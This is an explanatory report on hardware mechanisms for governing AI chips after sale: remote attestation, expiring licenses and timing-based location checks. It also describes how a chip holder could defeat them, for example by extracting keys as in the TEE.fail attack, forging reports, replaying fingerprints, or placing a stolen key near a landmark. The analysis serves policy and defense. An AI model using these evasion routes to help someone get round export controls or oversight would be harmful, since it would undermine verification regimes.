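# Remote attestation and expiring chip licenses when the holder goes offline

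## The chips, the holder and the party that wants a say

Remote attestation and expiring licenses are two proposed ways for an outside party, such as a government, to keep some control over AI chips after their sale. In remote attestation, a chip produces a signed statement of its identity and software, which someone elsewhere checks. An expiring license is a signed permission that lets a chip run for a set time or amount of work, after which the chip halts. Both depend on features of the chip and have to work while it is in someone else's building.

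An AI chip, also called a GPU or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100. Training is the long calculation that produces a model. Engineers usually measure its size by the number of floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. They call processing power in general *compute*.

### Why chips

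Leading models take enormous amounts of compute to train. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, estimate that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times over fourteen years. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer trains on. So anyone who wants to prevent a dangerous training run has something physical to look for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sums up the usual argument that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Big training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, export rules can keep chips from a buyer, and operations can be counted.

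By contrast, anyone with a dataset or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost and email it across a border. Chips also come from very few firms. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC in Taiwan dominates fabrication, and ASML in the Netherlands makes key manufacturing equipment. High-end data center AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite, so rules aimed at them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

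Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, though. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this and propose that an expert panel keep revising any legal compute threshold.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but those controls weaken once a shipment arrives. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that exporters and officials have no reliable way of knowing who holds a chip after export, and that no widely deployed technology stops an unauthorized user from running it. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and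 then shipped them to China. Setting up such a company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while exposing it can take investigators years.

Rules about training runs have a similar weakness because, as Ansari points out, they rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its own threshold for reporting.

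### Who controls what after delivery

The *holder* is whoever physically possesses the chips and controls their power, network and surroundings. The holder can unplug the network cable or filter its traffic. They can also cut the power at a chosen moment, open the casing, or study one chip in a laboratory for a year before touching the rest.

The outside party has only its secret keys and whatever behavior the manufacturer built into the chip before shipping. It can't switch anything off remotely unless the holder leaves a connection open, and even then every message passes through equipment the holder owns. The outside party is called the *verifier* when it checks a chip's proofs and the *issuer* when it uses its keys to sign license renewals. One agency could do both jobs, or two governments could split them.

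Engineers have built chip security largely to protect users from thieves and eavesdroppers, but here, as O'Gara and colleagues stress, the user may be the attacker. Some everyday devices already restrict their owners. An iPhone blocks unauthorized apps even when its owner wants them, and some video games rely on a security chip in the player's own computer to prevent cheating. A game publisher can tolerate a few successful cheats, but a government trying to keep a training cluster out of the wrong hands may not be able to tolerate even a few successful attacks.

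### Signatures, start-up checks and memory

Nearly everything in these proposals depends on digital signatures. A signer has two matched numbers, a public key and a secret private key, and uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. The signature doesn't hide the message. It also doesn't show when the signer produced it, so a saved copy of a true statement from last month would still pass the check.

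A *nonce*, a number used once, prevents the reuse of a recorded answer. The verifier puts a fresh random number in each request, and the chip has to include that number in the answer it signs. An answer recorded last month contains last month's number, so the verifier rejects it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes the reverse, in which the chip generates random data each time it starts and will compute only once the issuer has signed that data.

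Three sorts of signed message matter here, and they differ in where the secret lies.

| Signed message | Whose private key | Where that key sits | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation report | The chip's own attestation key | Inside the chip, with the holder | The verifier |
| Firmware | The manufacturer's | With the manufacturer | The chip, at start-up |
| License | The issuer's | With the issuer | The chip, before it computes |

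Attestation depends on a secret key inside a machine that the holder can take apart. A holder who extracts the key can sign false reports on any computer. Licenses don't have that weakness, because the chip needs only the issuer's public key, which the holder can safely read. But the chip must prevent the holder from replacing that key with their own, since they could then sign their own licenses.

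*Firmware* is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. If firmware enforces the licensing rule, a holder could try to load firmware without the rule. The standard defense is *secure boot*, in which the chip checks for the manufacturer's signature at start-up and runs only firmware that carries it. But firmware released before the rule existed is also signed. *Rollback protection* blocks those older versions with a one-way counter that stores the lowest version number the chip will accept. After an update raises the counter, earlier versions no longer start. Any signed release at or above the stored number still starts, and Petrie warns that a single flawed release stays exploitable on every chip that never moved past it.

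The counter and the record of which licenses a chip has used must both survive a power cut, because the holder controls the power. Ordinary working memory loses its contents when the power stops. *Non-volatile* memory keeps them, but the common type, flash, is usually easy to rewrite from outside, so a holder could restore last month's contents and reuse last month's license. One sturdier option is a row of microscopic fuses that the chip burns one at a time and cannot restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits, which would limit how many licenses it could record in its lifetime.

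Much of this already exists in products on sale. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100, which lists secure boot and rollback protection. Ansari adds that the H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture and can produce attestation reports. Nvidia sells these features to cloud customers who want to keep their data private from the company renting them the machine. Protecting a chip from a government that can examine it in a laboratory is harder.

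### Mechanisms that report and mechanisms that stop

There are two kinds of proposal. In the first, the chip reports on itself, and people decide whether and how to respond. Remote attestation works this way, as do location checks, in which servers at known places send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. In the second kind, the chip itself stops or slows down. Under an expiring license, the chip has an *allowance*, which is the running time or work it may still do under licenses it has already accepted. The allowance decreases with use, and when it reaches zero the chip halts or runs extremely slowly until a new license arrives.

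The two families behave differently when the holder goes offline. With a reporting mechanism, the verifier learns that reports have stopped, which may be useful to know, but the chip computes as fast as before. With a stopping mechanism, the chip halts by default unless it receives a new license from outside, so the issuer can shut it down by withholding the next license, without having to reach the chip.

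The literature calls this "offline licensing" because the chip checks the license itself, with no live connection. A chip on an isolated network can have a valid license; Petrie notes that the owner could collect the chips' identity numbers and apply by email. For a licensed chip, going offline therefore means losing the supply of renewals, whether or not the chip is connected to a network.

An issuer can combine the families by requiring a fresh attestation or a location check before it signs the next license, so that a chip that fails gets no new license. Intel's On Demand program is a commercial version of the lock, in which customers buy licenses to unlock functions already present in the processor and the worst outcome for Intel is a lost sale.

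### Where the proposals came from

In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, with a back door so that officials could listen to phone calls. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use, and advocates of the newer schemes are careful to distinguish them from Clipper.

When the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls in October 2023, it asked for hardware-based ways to limit the training of dangerous models and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt. In January 2024, CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The report introduced the term "on-chip governance" and distinguished reporting, which it called "verification", from stopping, which it called "operating licenses". Gabriel Kulp and colleagues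 at the research organization RAND developed expiring licenses further in a report the same year. According to Ansari's summary, a chip in their version drops to 1% of its performance when its license lapses.

Both were broad surveys. Petrie's 2024 paper turned the idea into a specific firmware design, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) followed with a hardware design that spreads thousands of small license-checking circuits, called *security blocks*, across each chip. Meanwhile, location checks have appeared in bills in the US Congress and in software from Nvidia.

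How soon these mechanisms could be used depends on the opponent they must withstand. Petrie thought firmware licensing could be deployed on existing chips within a year, but conceded that it would be vulnerable to physical attack. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden the hardware. In 2026 Ansari still rated built-in off-switches as a research problem, and attestation as near-term if it builds on existing commercial features but not if it has to withstand a state that holds the chips.

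### Three kinds of holder

CNAS distinguishes three settings, according to how much a holder will spend on defeating the mechanism and how much the holder minds getting caught.

In a minimally adversarial setting, according to the definition that O'Gara and colleagues quote, attackers spend little and are "very averse to being discovered". A cloud company that rents out its chips and wants to buy more next year fits this description reasonably well. In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden, like the smuggler with the shell company in Malaysia. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and don't care about being discovered. An example would be a state that has withdrawn from an agreement, or a company that publicly refuses to comply and has a government's support.

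These differences determine how much protection is enough. CNAS suggests making chips *tamper-evident* as a fairly early step, so that any attempt to open them leaves a mark an inspector can find. Ansari argues that this is the right standard in general, by analogy with nuclear inspections. It suits the cloud company and probably worries the smuggler, but it adds very little when a holder openly refuses to comply, because the refusal is already public and inspectors aren't let in. The situation can also change after the manufacturer has fixed the strength of a chip's defenses. For example, a government that rejects the rules might take over a cloud company's data center.

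A holder may also have a legitimate reason to disconnect its chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that many leading developers are considering cutting sensitive systems off from outside networks to protect their models from theft. If a data center stopped reporting, a verifier would have to work out whether the holder was protecting its models or evading oversight. A holder that could forge the reports might evade oversight without going offline at all. Expiring licenses instead require the holder to renew them to keep its chips running, unless it has saved up enough licenses beforehand or can remove the lock. How many months a holder could keep computing this way, and whether a delay of that length would justify the effort of building the system, depend on details of each mechanism that the early proposals mostly left open.

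## Remote attestation: how a chip proves its state, and how the proof is forged

Nvidia's attestation feature is meant for cloud customers, such as a hospital that processes patient records on rented GPUs and wants to know that the cloud company's staff can't read them. Nvidia's *confidential computing* encrypts data on its way in and out of the chip and prevents the server's administrators from accessing the GPU's memory. Attestation lets the customer check that this protection is on before sending any data. Proposals for governing AI chips would reuse this check, but a government would run it instead of the customer.

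A GPU can't provide the protection alone. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies that the server's main processor, the CPU, must support either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The CPU uses this feature to set up a *confidential virtual machine*, a software environment whose memory the rest of the server can't read, and the GPU works only for that environment. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across many servers, calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor". A verifier who trusts this environment is therefore also trusting a processor made by Intel or AMD.

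### From the fused key to the verdict

Nvidia publishes only an outline of how attestation works inside the chip. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the procedure on an H100 by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the GPU and comparing them with the company's patents.

The procedure begins at the factory, where Nvidia burns a secret number called the *device identity key* into microscopic fuses. Each GPU gets a different key, nobody can rewrite it, and only one small security processor within the GPU can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

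Each time the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware. It also *measures* the firmware, which means computing a hash, a short number that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. The GPU then combines its fused secret with some of these measurements to derive another key pair, the attestation key, so the same chip with different firmware has a different attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports.

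The customer's checking software now collects five certificates, each of which vouches for the one before it.

| Certificate | Where the software gets it | What signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | The GPU's identity key |
| Device identity | The GPU | Nvidia's provisioning authority |
| Provisioner | Nvidia's driver | The authority for that GPU model |
| Model | Nvidia's driver | Nvidia's root authority |
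| Root | Nvidia's driver, then replaced with a trusted local copy | Itself |

The software replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy because the driver runs on the server, and a corrupted driver could supply a false root that makes a false certificate chain appear valid. It then verifies the signatures and checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

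If the chain is valid, the software sends a nonce and requests the report. An H100 report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also has a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The GPU signs the whole report with the attestation key.

To check the hashes, the software downloads the expected values for those versions from another Nvidia service, checks that Nvidia signed these too, and compares them with the report one by one. If any value doesn't match, the GPU fails the check. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state, and programs can start.

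A remote verifier would see the result as a list of fields. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* gives the full list, which includes whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched, the status of each certificate, the hardware model, an identifier for the individual GPU, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. No field gives the GPU's owner, the building it is in or the program it is about to run.

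A chip can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working, but this repair changes the hardware's measurements. Nvidia warned in an advisory that older drivers don't recognize the change and report a mismatch. A government that treated every failed report as a violation would accuse some holders whose chips had only been repaired.

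The procedure also depends on Nvidia at every stage. The company installs the secret, signs the certificates, publishes the expected values and decides which keys to revoke. Intel runs an attestation service that can cover a CPU and an Nvidia GPU together, but it forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia for checking. According to Intel's documentation, the customer gets no verdict if Nvidia's service is down, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. Customers can tolerate that, but two governments using attestation to verify a treaty might not accept one American company as the judge of every report, particularly when outsiders can't inspect most of the design. With the H100's protection switched on, Gu and colleagues could still read non-zero values from 1,042 internal register fields, and no public document explains what they all do.

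The chip's vendor may also be able to forge reports. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), vendors of protected processors can vouch for a machine's attestation key because they know the key or the secret from which the machine derives it. A vendor with a copy of either could sign a false report, and the verifier could not detect the forgery from the signature.

### What a valid report establishes

If nobody has stolen a key, a valid report shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU of a certain model was running known firmware in a known configuration when it answered the nonce. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for running AI on protected CPUs and GPUs, describes a similarly narrow conclusion for the verifier, that the device is an Nvidia Hopper GPU with confidential computing switched on.

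The report doesn't identify who controls the chip, so the smuggler's 2,400 chips would pass in Malaysia and again in China. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in CPU attestation, which certifies what code is running but not where. A location check is meant to fill that gap by timing the signed reply.

A report from the GPU also doesn't reveal what the GPU is computing. The firmware it covers is the same whether the chip is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. To learn about the work, the verifier has to rely on the software in the confidential virtual machine, and on the CPU's report that this software is what it appears to be. *PAL\*M* (2026) builds on that approach to attest to properties of large generative models. Its security model assumes that the attacker controls the host machine but that the H100 and the Intel processor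 both work as described. A holder with a laboratory can attack the chips themselves, so a more detailed report isn't necessarily harder to forge.

A report also stops being reliable evidence almost immediately. The holder can change the GPU's mode setting and reset the chip a minute after passing attestation, and the verifier won't detect the change until it asks for another report and doesn't get one.

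### Why a chip that fails keeps running

Attestation by itself doesn't stop a chip from computing. In confidential mode, programs start only after the checks succeed, but the holder can leave the mode off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same eight B200 GPUs with the mode on and off. On a well-configured system, the mode reduced throughput by about 1–3% when the GPUs were answering queries and 10–13% when they were training. The training slowdown came entirely from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. On these figures, a holder who gives up attestation to train a forbidden model would train a little faster.

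Nvidia does not want to change this. In a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors."

Attestation constrains a chip's holder only when the holder needs something that depends on a good report. In commercial use, this is the customer's data, since a hospital won't send its records to a machine that fails attestation. For a cloud company that buys new chips every year, a government could make the next shipment depend on reports from the last one. Withholding shipments is a weaker threat against a state that already has all the chips it wants. The state could stop sending reports, lose access to future shipments, and keep training on the chips it has. To affect those chips, the government would have to make them need a license to keep running, and grant the license only in return for a good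 report.

This also determines who would forge a report. Forgery is useful to a holder who hopes to keep the shipments, customers or licenses while secretly breaking the rules, but not to one who has already broken openly with the verifier.

### Stolen keys

Every signed report relies on a secret inside the holder's own hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. With stolen attestation keys, they could run GPU workloads outside the protected environment and still pass attestation. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attestation keys came from Intel processors and that the researchers extracted other private signing keys from the AMD machines.

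None of these keys came from a GPU. The researchers undermined Nvidia's protection through the host processor it relies on, and they told SecurityWeek that this was enough to break GPU attestation too. A GPU's signed statement about its own model and firmware still depends on a secret that TEE.fail didn't extract. But almost everything a government would want to know about a chip's work, such as whether approved monitoring software is running, comes through the host, and the attack lets the chip's holder fake that information.

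Neither AMD nor Intel promised a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) refers to the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, which would probably be expensive. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory.

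Nvidia had drawn the line somewhat differently in a white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, which puts "basic physical attacks" in scope, including eavesdropping on the connections inside a server, and excludes only "sophisticated" ones. Yet it leaves the protection of the server's own memory to the CPU vendors, who exclude physical attacks. This gap is tolerable for a cloud customer, because an attacker would have to get into a guarded data center with tools, but a chip holder who owns the data center already has that access.

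Getting a key out of the GPU itself looks considerably harder. Gu and colleagues point out that modern GPUs have dense, layered packaging, and that opening one to probe its internal connections has a high chance of destroying it. But a holder with thousands of chips could ruin some while learning how. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, think existing laboratory instruments, such as ion beams and laser microscopes, could extract the keys. Ansari quotes RAND's judgment that the existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack." Nobody in these sources demonstrates extracting an H100's identity key, so the cost is unknown. It is safer for a treaty to assume that a well-funded state could do it.

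Each GPU has its own key, so someone who extracts one can impersonate that GPU from any computer, as often as they like, but can't impersonate any other GPU. A smuggler who wanted all 2,400 chips to appear to be in Malaysia while they worked in China would need 2,400 keys. A stolen host key covers more GPUs, because one host serves several (eight in the servers tested by Gu and colleagues and by Asad and Grunseid). A verifier could notice if the same processor appeared in attestations for an implausible number of GPUs.

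### Revoking keys and guarding sites

When a verifier learns that a key has been stolen, it can stop accepting the key's signatures, and Nvidia's procedure already checks the revocation status of every certificate. But the theft is hard to detect, because a false report signed with a stolen key is mathematically identical to a true one, and a holder who took the key in their own laboratory has reason to keep the theft secret. After TEE.fail, a verifier could in principle reject every server model that the attack works on, but that would also disqualify all the honest holders who own those servers. Revocation stops the holder from passing a check but has no effect on the chip, so whether it hurts the holder depends on what they need.

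Physical security would prevent the theft. Rezabek and colleagues propose that a protected virtual machine supply evidence from both the processor's maker and the data center's operator. They tie the CPU's report to measurements from a separate security module in the operator's server, so that an attacker with a stolen CPU key and a machine at home can't pass that machine off as part of a guarded facility. They prove that the combination remains secure even if the host's software is malicious. *TEE Anchor* likewise proposes an organization's endorsement as a defense against physical attacks.

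Relying on the operator's endorsement makes sense for a cloud customer, because the operator has a reputation to protect and little to gain from attacking its own servers. In chip governance, the operator is often the holder, and its endorsement is then just the holder's own claim. An endorsement is more useful when a third party runs the data center. If a foreign company rents GPUs in a large American cloud provider's data center, the provider can keep the company's engineers away from the hardware. Without such a third party, the verifier needs its own guards, cameras or inspectors on site, and it would lose that protection as soon as a government expelled them.

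### Recognizing a chip without a key

Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between any two GPUs of the same model, and some of them affect timing in ways that ordinary software can measure. If those differences identify a chip, a verifier could recognize it even after someone had stolen its key.

Tee and Happel turn this into a protocol. Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer runs a measuring program on it with many random inputs, called seeds, and stores the results. Later, the verifier sends the GPU one of these seeds, the GPU runs the program with it, and the verifier compares the result with the stored one. The verifier uses each seed only once, like a nonce, so the holder can't replay a recorded result.

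In each round, their program makes the GPU's processing units race to read and increase a shared counter. A GPU like the H200 has more than a hundred of these units running in parallel, and the order in which they reach the counter depends partly on the individual chip. The seed varies which thread within each unit takes part and how long it waits, so each seed produces a different pattern. The fingerprint is the full list of results over many rounds.

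The test covered 24 rented H200s, with ten runs per seed on each GPU and two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. Eight of every ten runs served as the stored record and the other two as the later check. A single run matched the correct GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was 98.5%.

That's a good result for a prototype, but the test used only 24 GPUs, and a leading cluster has 100,000 or more. At 98.5% accuracy, a check of 100,000 chips would misidentify 1,500. More runs per check would presumably reduce the errors, and Tee and Happel expect to need more as the number of chips grows. The stored answers also take time to collect. Eight runs of 2.9 seconds for each seed, with one fresh seed a week for five years, would take roughly 100 minutes per chip before it leaves the factory. Chips already in use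 have no stored answers, and creating them now would require the holder's cooperation.

Heat and age could also stop a chip from matching its fingerprint. Tee and Happel haven't yet established that a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts and changes in temperature. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, report somewhat encouraging results with a different method, which measures how long each processing unit takes to reach various parts of the memory. They ran a consumer GPU, an RTX 5090, at full load for six hours and measured these delays every minute. The correlation with the first set of measurements never fell below 0.9997.

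Their method can also identify a chip's class, because GPU generations arrange their memory differently. A B200 is two pieces of silicon in one package, and the extra delay for crossing between them shows up clearly in the measurements, so a holder would have trouble passing off an older model as a B200. But the two chips that Alpay and Alpay compared for individual identity were different products, which are easier to tell apart than two of the same model. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared chips of the same model, though only one pair of L40 GPUs. Their average delays were nearly identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but their maps differed enough for a classifier to separate them every time.

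The most serious doubt is whether a determined holder could imitate a chip. A map of delays that stays constant for hours is easy to record and replay, so by Tee and Happel's reasoning the Alpay method would suit a tenant checking on a cloud company better than a government checking on a hostile state. Varying the seed helps only if the holder can't predict the answers. A holder can run the program on the GPU millions of times and try to model its behavior, and Tee and Happel accept that their design hasn't been tested against this. They suggest keeping different measuring programs in reserve, so that a holder who has learned to imitate the chip's answers to one can't be sure of passing the next.

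If the verifier also uses the reply time to estimate distance, a holder could distort the estimate by running the program faster. Finishing the 2.9-second program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for light to reach a point about 4,300 kilometers away and come back.

Fingerprints replace only the part of attestation that identifies the chip. They don't show what firmware the chip is running, and they can't stop it any more than a signed report can. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a host can cut the power or refuse to run the probe.

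### Proving needs a secret, checking does not

A chip can check someone else's signature with only a public key, but it needs a secret to prove its own identity. At start-up, the H100 verifies Nvidia's signature on the firmware, and later it signs a report with its private attestation key.

The holder's hardware only checks expiring licenses, so stealing keys from it, as TEE.fail does, would not help anyone make a license. The holder has to defeat the check instead. Ansari lists ways this might happen, including mistakes in the license-validation logic and physical interference that corrupts either the verification or the count of the remaining allowance.

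The two kinds of attack also spread differently. A stolen key keeps working without further access to the chip. Physical interference with a license check affects only one chip, so the holder has to repeat the work on each one. A flaw in the checking logic is more dangerous because every chip of that design shares it, and discovering it once may be enough to defeat the check on all of them.

An issuer loses this advantage if it refuses to renew a license until the chip has attested to its firmware, its location, or having used up its earlier licenses. Renewal then depends on the secret inside the holder's machine, and a holder who has extracted that secret can send a false report and receive a genuine license.

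## Location checks and what it means when a chip stops answering

An attestation report looks the same whether the chip sent it from Malaysia or from China. A location check adds a clock: a server at a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. That time caps the distance between them:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The signal speed is at most the speed of light, and the formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. The nonce stops the holder from answering early, since nobody can sign a random number before it arrives.

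GPS is far more precise, to within about three meters at best, but the receiver calculates its own position and the verifier has to trust what it reports. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, faking GPS signals costs as little as $200. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) adds that the signals often fail to get through data center walls. Timing locates a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the method, but it is much harder to fake.

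### From one mile to one continent

In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, imagines a trusted device inside the data center that challenges each GPU and gets a signed reply in under 10 microseconds. Light travels about 3 kilometers in that time, and the signal has to go to the GPU and back, so the GPU must be within about 1.5 kilometers, or roughly a mile, of the device.

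Foster suggests using a locked-down iPhone as the device, wired into the data center's internal network and located by satellite. The phone would challenge the GPUs one at a time. At 10 microseconds per GPU, checking 100,000 GPUs would take one second.

Each millisecond a chip spends signing adds 150 kilometers to the cap on its distance, so the one-mile result needs a GPU that can sign within a few microseconds. A verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but a holder who found a way to sign faster would then appear closer than they were.

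The check shows only that the chips are within a mile of the phone, so it also depends on where the phone is. Foster trusts modern iPhones because they are very hard to jailbreak, but that protects only the phone's software. If the phone relied on ordinary GPS, a holder could move it abroad with the chips, feed it false satellite signals, and still pass the check. A landmark in someone else's building avoids this problem, though it will usually be farther from the chips.

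Export enforcement doesn't need one-mile precision. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from one of the smuggler's supposedly Malaysian chips in 10 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 1,500 kilometers away, which rules out mainland China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. IAPS treats this as a separate, easier problem because the regulator only has to establish that a chip is not in a restricted country. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* also expects only coarse precision from signed network measurements, enough to distinguish North America from northeast Asia.

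Such a system might not need much equipment. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and a system aimed at a few smuggling routes could manage with fewer. The operator could rent servers from cloud companies. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would only need to update its chips' firmware.

### What a holder can fake

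A holder can easily delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. If the chip in Shenzhen delays its answer to 30 milliseconds, the cap on its distance rises to 4,500 kilometers. Waiting cannot produce the 10-millisecond reply that would place it near Singapore. With several landmarks, each reply time gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Delays widen the circles, and AI Frontiers notes that the possible area could grow to cover the whole globe, which would itself be a warning sign.

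Speeding up the signal is a more serious attack. Light in glass fiber travels at roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space, and internet routes can be indirect and congested. A verifier who assumes these ordinary delays gets a tighter estimate of the chip's distance, but IAPS warns that a holder could beat it with *dark fiber*, a private line without the usual congestion and detours. Assuming the full speed of light prevents this attack, but it loosens the cap on distance, so the verifier needs more landmarks. For example, a chip 1,000 kilometers away on an ordinary connection might take 15 milliseconds to answer, which would only place it within 2,250 kilometers.

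Estimating the chip's specific location, instead of capping its distance, gives the holder another way to cheat. The holder can shift the estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others.

A holder who extracts a GPU's key can pass even the strictest timing check. The landmark measures the distance to whatever device signs the nonce, so the holder can leave the key on a cheap computer in Malaysia and ship the GPU to China. Forwarding the challenges from Malaysia to the GPU wouldn't work, because the extra distance would lengthen the response time.

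A location check doesn't show who is using a chip, even when the chip is where it should be. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

### When the answers stop

A holder who can't fake a reply to a location check can disconnect the chip instead. The verifier then knows only that an expected reply didn't arrive. The chip may be on its way to China, but it may also be broken, waiting for repair, or at a site that is lawfully kept offline.

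IAPS lists chips that stop reporting among the things a regulator should investigate, but a large fleet will always have some. Suppose 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips, or about 1,000, are silent for innocent reasons on any given day. If a smuggler has just taken another 100, the verifier sees 1,100 silent chips, and a randomly chosen one has only a 9% chance of being stolen.

Waiting makes it easier to tell which silent chips are suspicious. Suppose the rules give owners 30 days to get a silent chip answering again, and 95% of the innocent ones return within that time. If an ownership register, which records each chip's owner, site and status, lists 40 of the 50 innocent chips still silent as dead or at approved offline sites, only 10 innocent chips remain unexplained.

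| Silent chips | Innocent | Stolen | Share stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first day | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| After 30 days | 50 | 100 | 67% |
| After checking the register | 10 | 100 | 91% |

These percentages depend on invented numbers, but as long as most faults get fixed before the deadline, a chip that is still silent after it is more likely to have been moved than one that has just stopped answering. The register also shows whether the silent chips are from the same site. At a site with 100 chips the verifier would expect one to be silent, so if all 100 stop on the same afternoon, either the network has failed or somebody has taken the chips away.

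A careful smuggler would remove a few chips at a time so that the number going silent each day looks normal. But those chips never come back online, so each batch misses its deadline in turn. The smuggler could instead report them as dead or as moved to an isolated site, so inspections are needed to check such reports. An inspector can ask to see the dead chips. For isolated sites, Foster's phone could in principle run the roll call on the internal network, and staff could take only the signed result out of the site.

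Inspections alone also miss a lot. Foster describes a data center in Singapore that Nvidia inspected and approved, but that was empty when the company returned a week or two later. Daily pings would have shown the change almost at once, but a 30-day deadline would still have given the smugglers a month, by which time the chips could be running in China.

### Who minds being noticed

Like a failed attestation, silence hurts a chip's holder only if they still want something from the verifier's side. A cloud company would rather explain a fault than lose its supplier. A smuggler has less to lose, because a shell company is easy to replace. In the smuggler's case, the silence is more useful as a lead on the people behind the shell company. IAPS expects location checks to help expose shipping companies and fronts further up the supply chain, which a smuggler may find harder to replace.

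If a government openly seizes a data center, the verifier learns very little from the chips' failure to answer that it won't also learn from the news. With a good register, the verifier would at least know how many chips of each model the government took, and so the most computing the government could do with them, but the verifier couldn't reduce that amount. Foster accepts that location checks don't prevent theft, and therefore also wants chips to need periodic licenses.

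IAPS makes a similar distinction. It thinks timing checks would dissuade most adversaries, and that combining them with a register would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state adversaries.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026. They judged tracking methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. Pings were more robust than other location methods, inventory software, and inspections by mail or video. They were also more cost-effective than physical inspections and scaled better.

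CSET prefers a centralized ping system, with inspectors to follow up its leads. One body would know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and would report any that turn up elsewhere. That body could be the chip designer, a trusted third party, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, because a chip seller would have a conflict of interest in checking up on its own customers.

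A chip's silence is easier to interpret when a single body is responsible for the records. If every reseller kept its own, a chip that had changed hands three times could stop answering without anyone being sure who should explain why.

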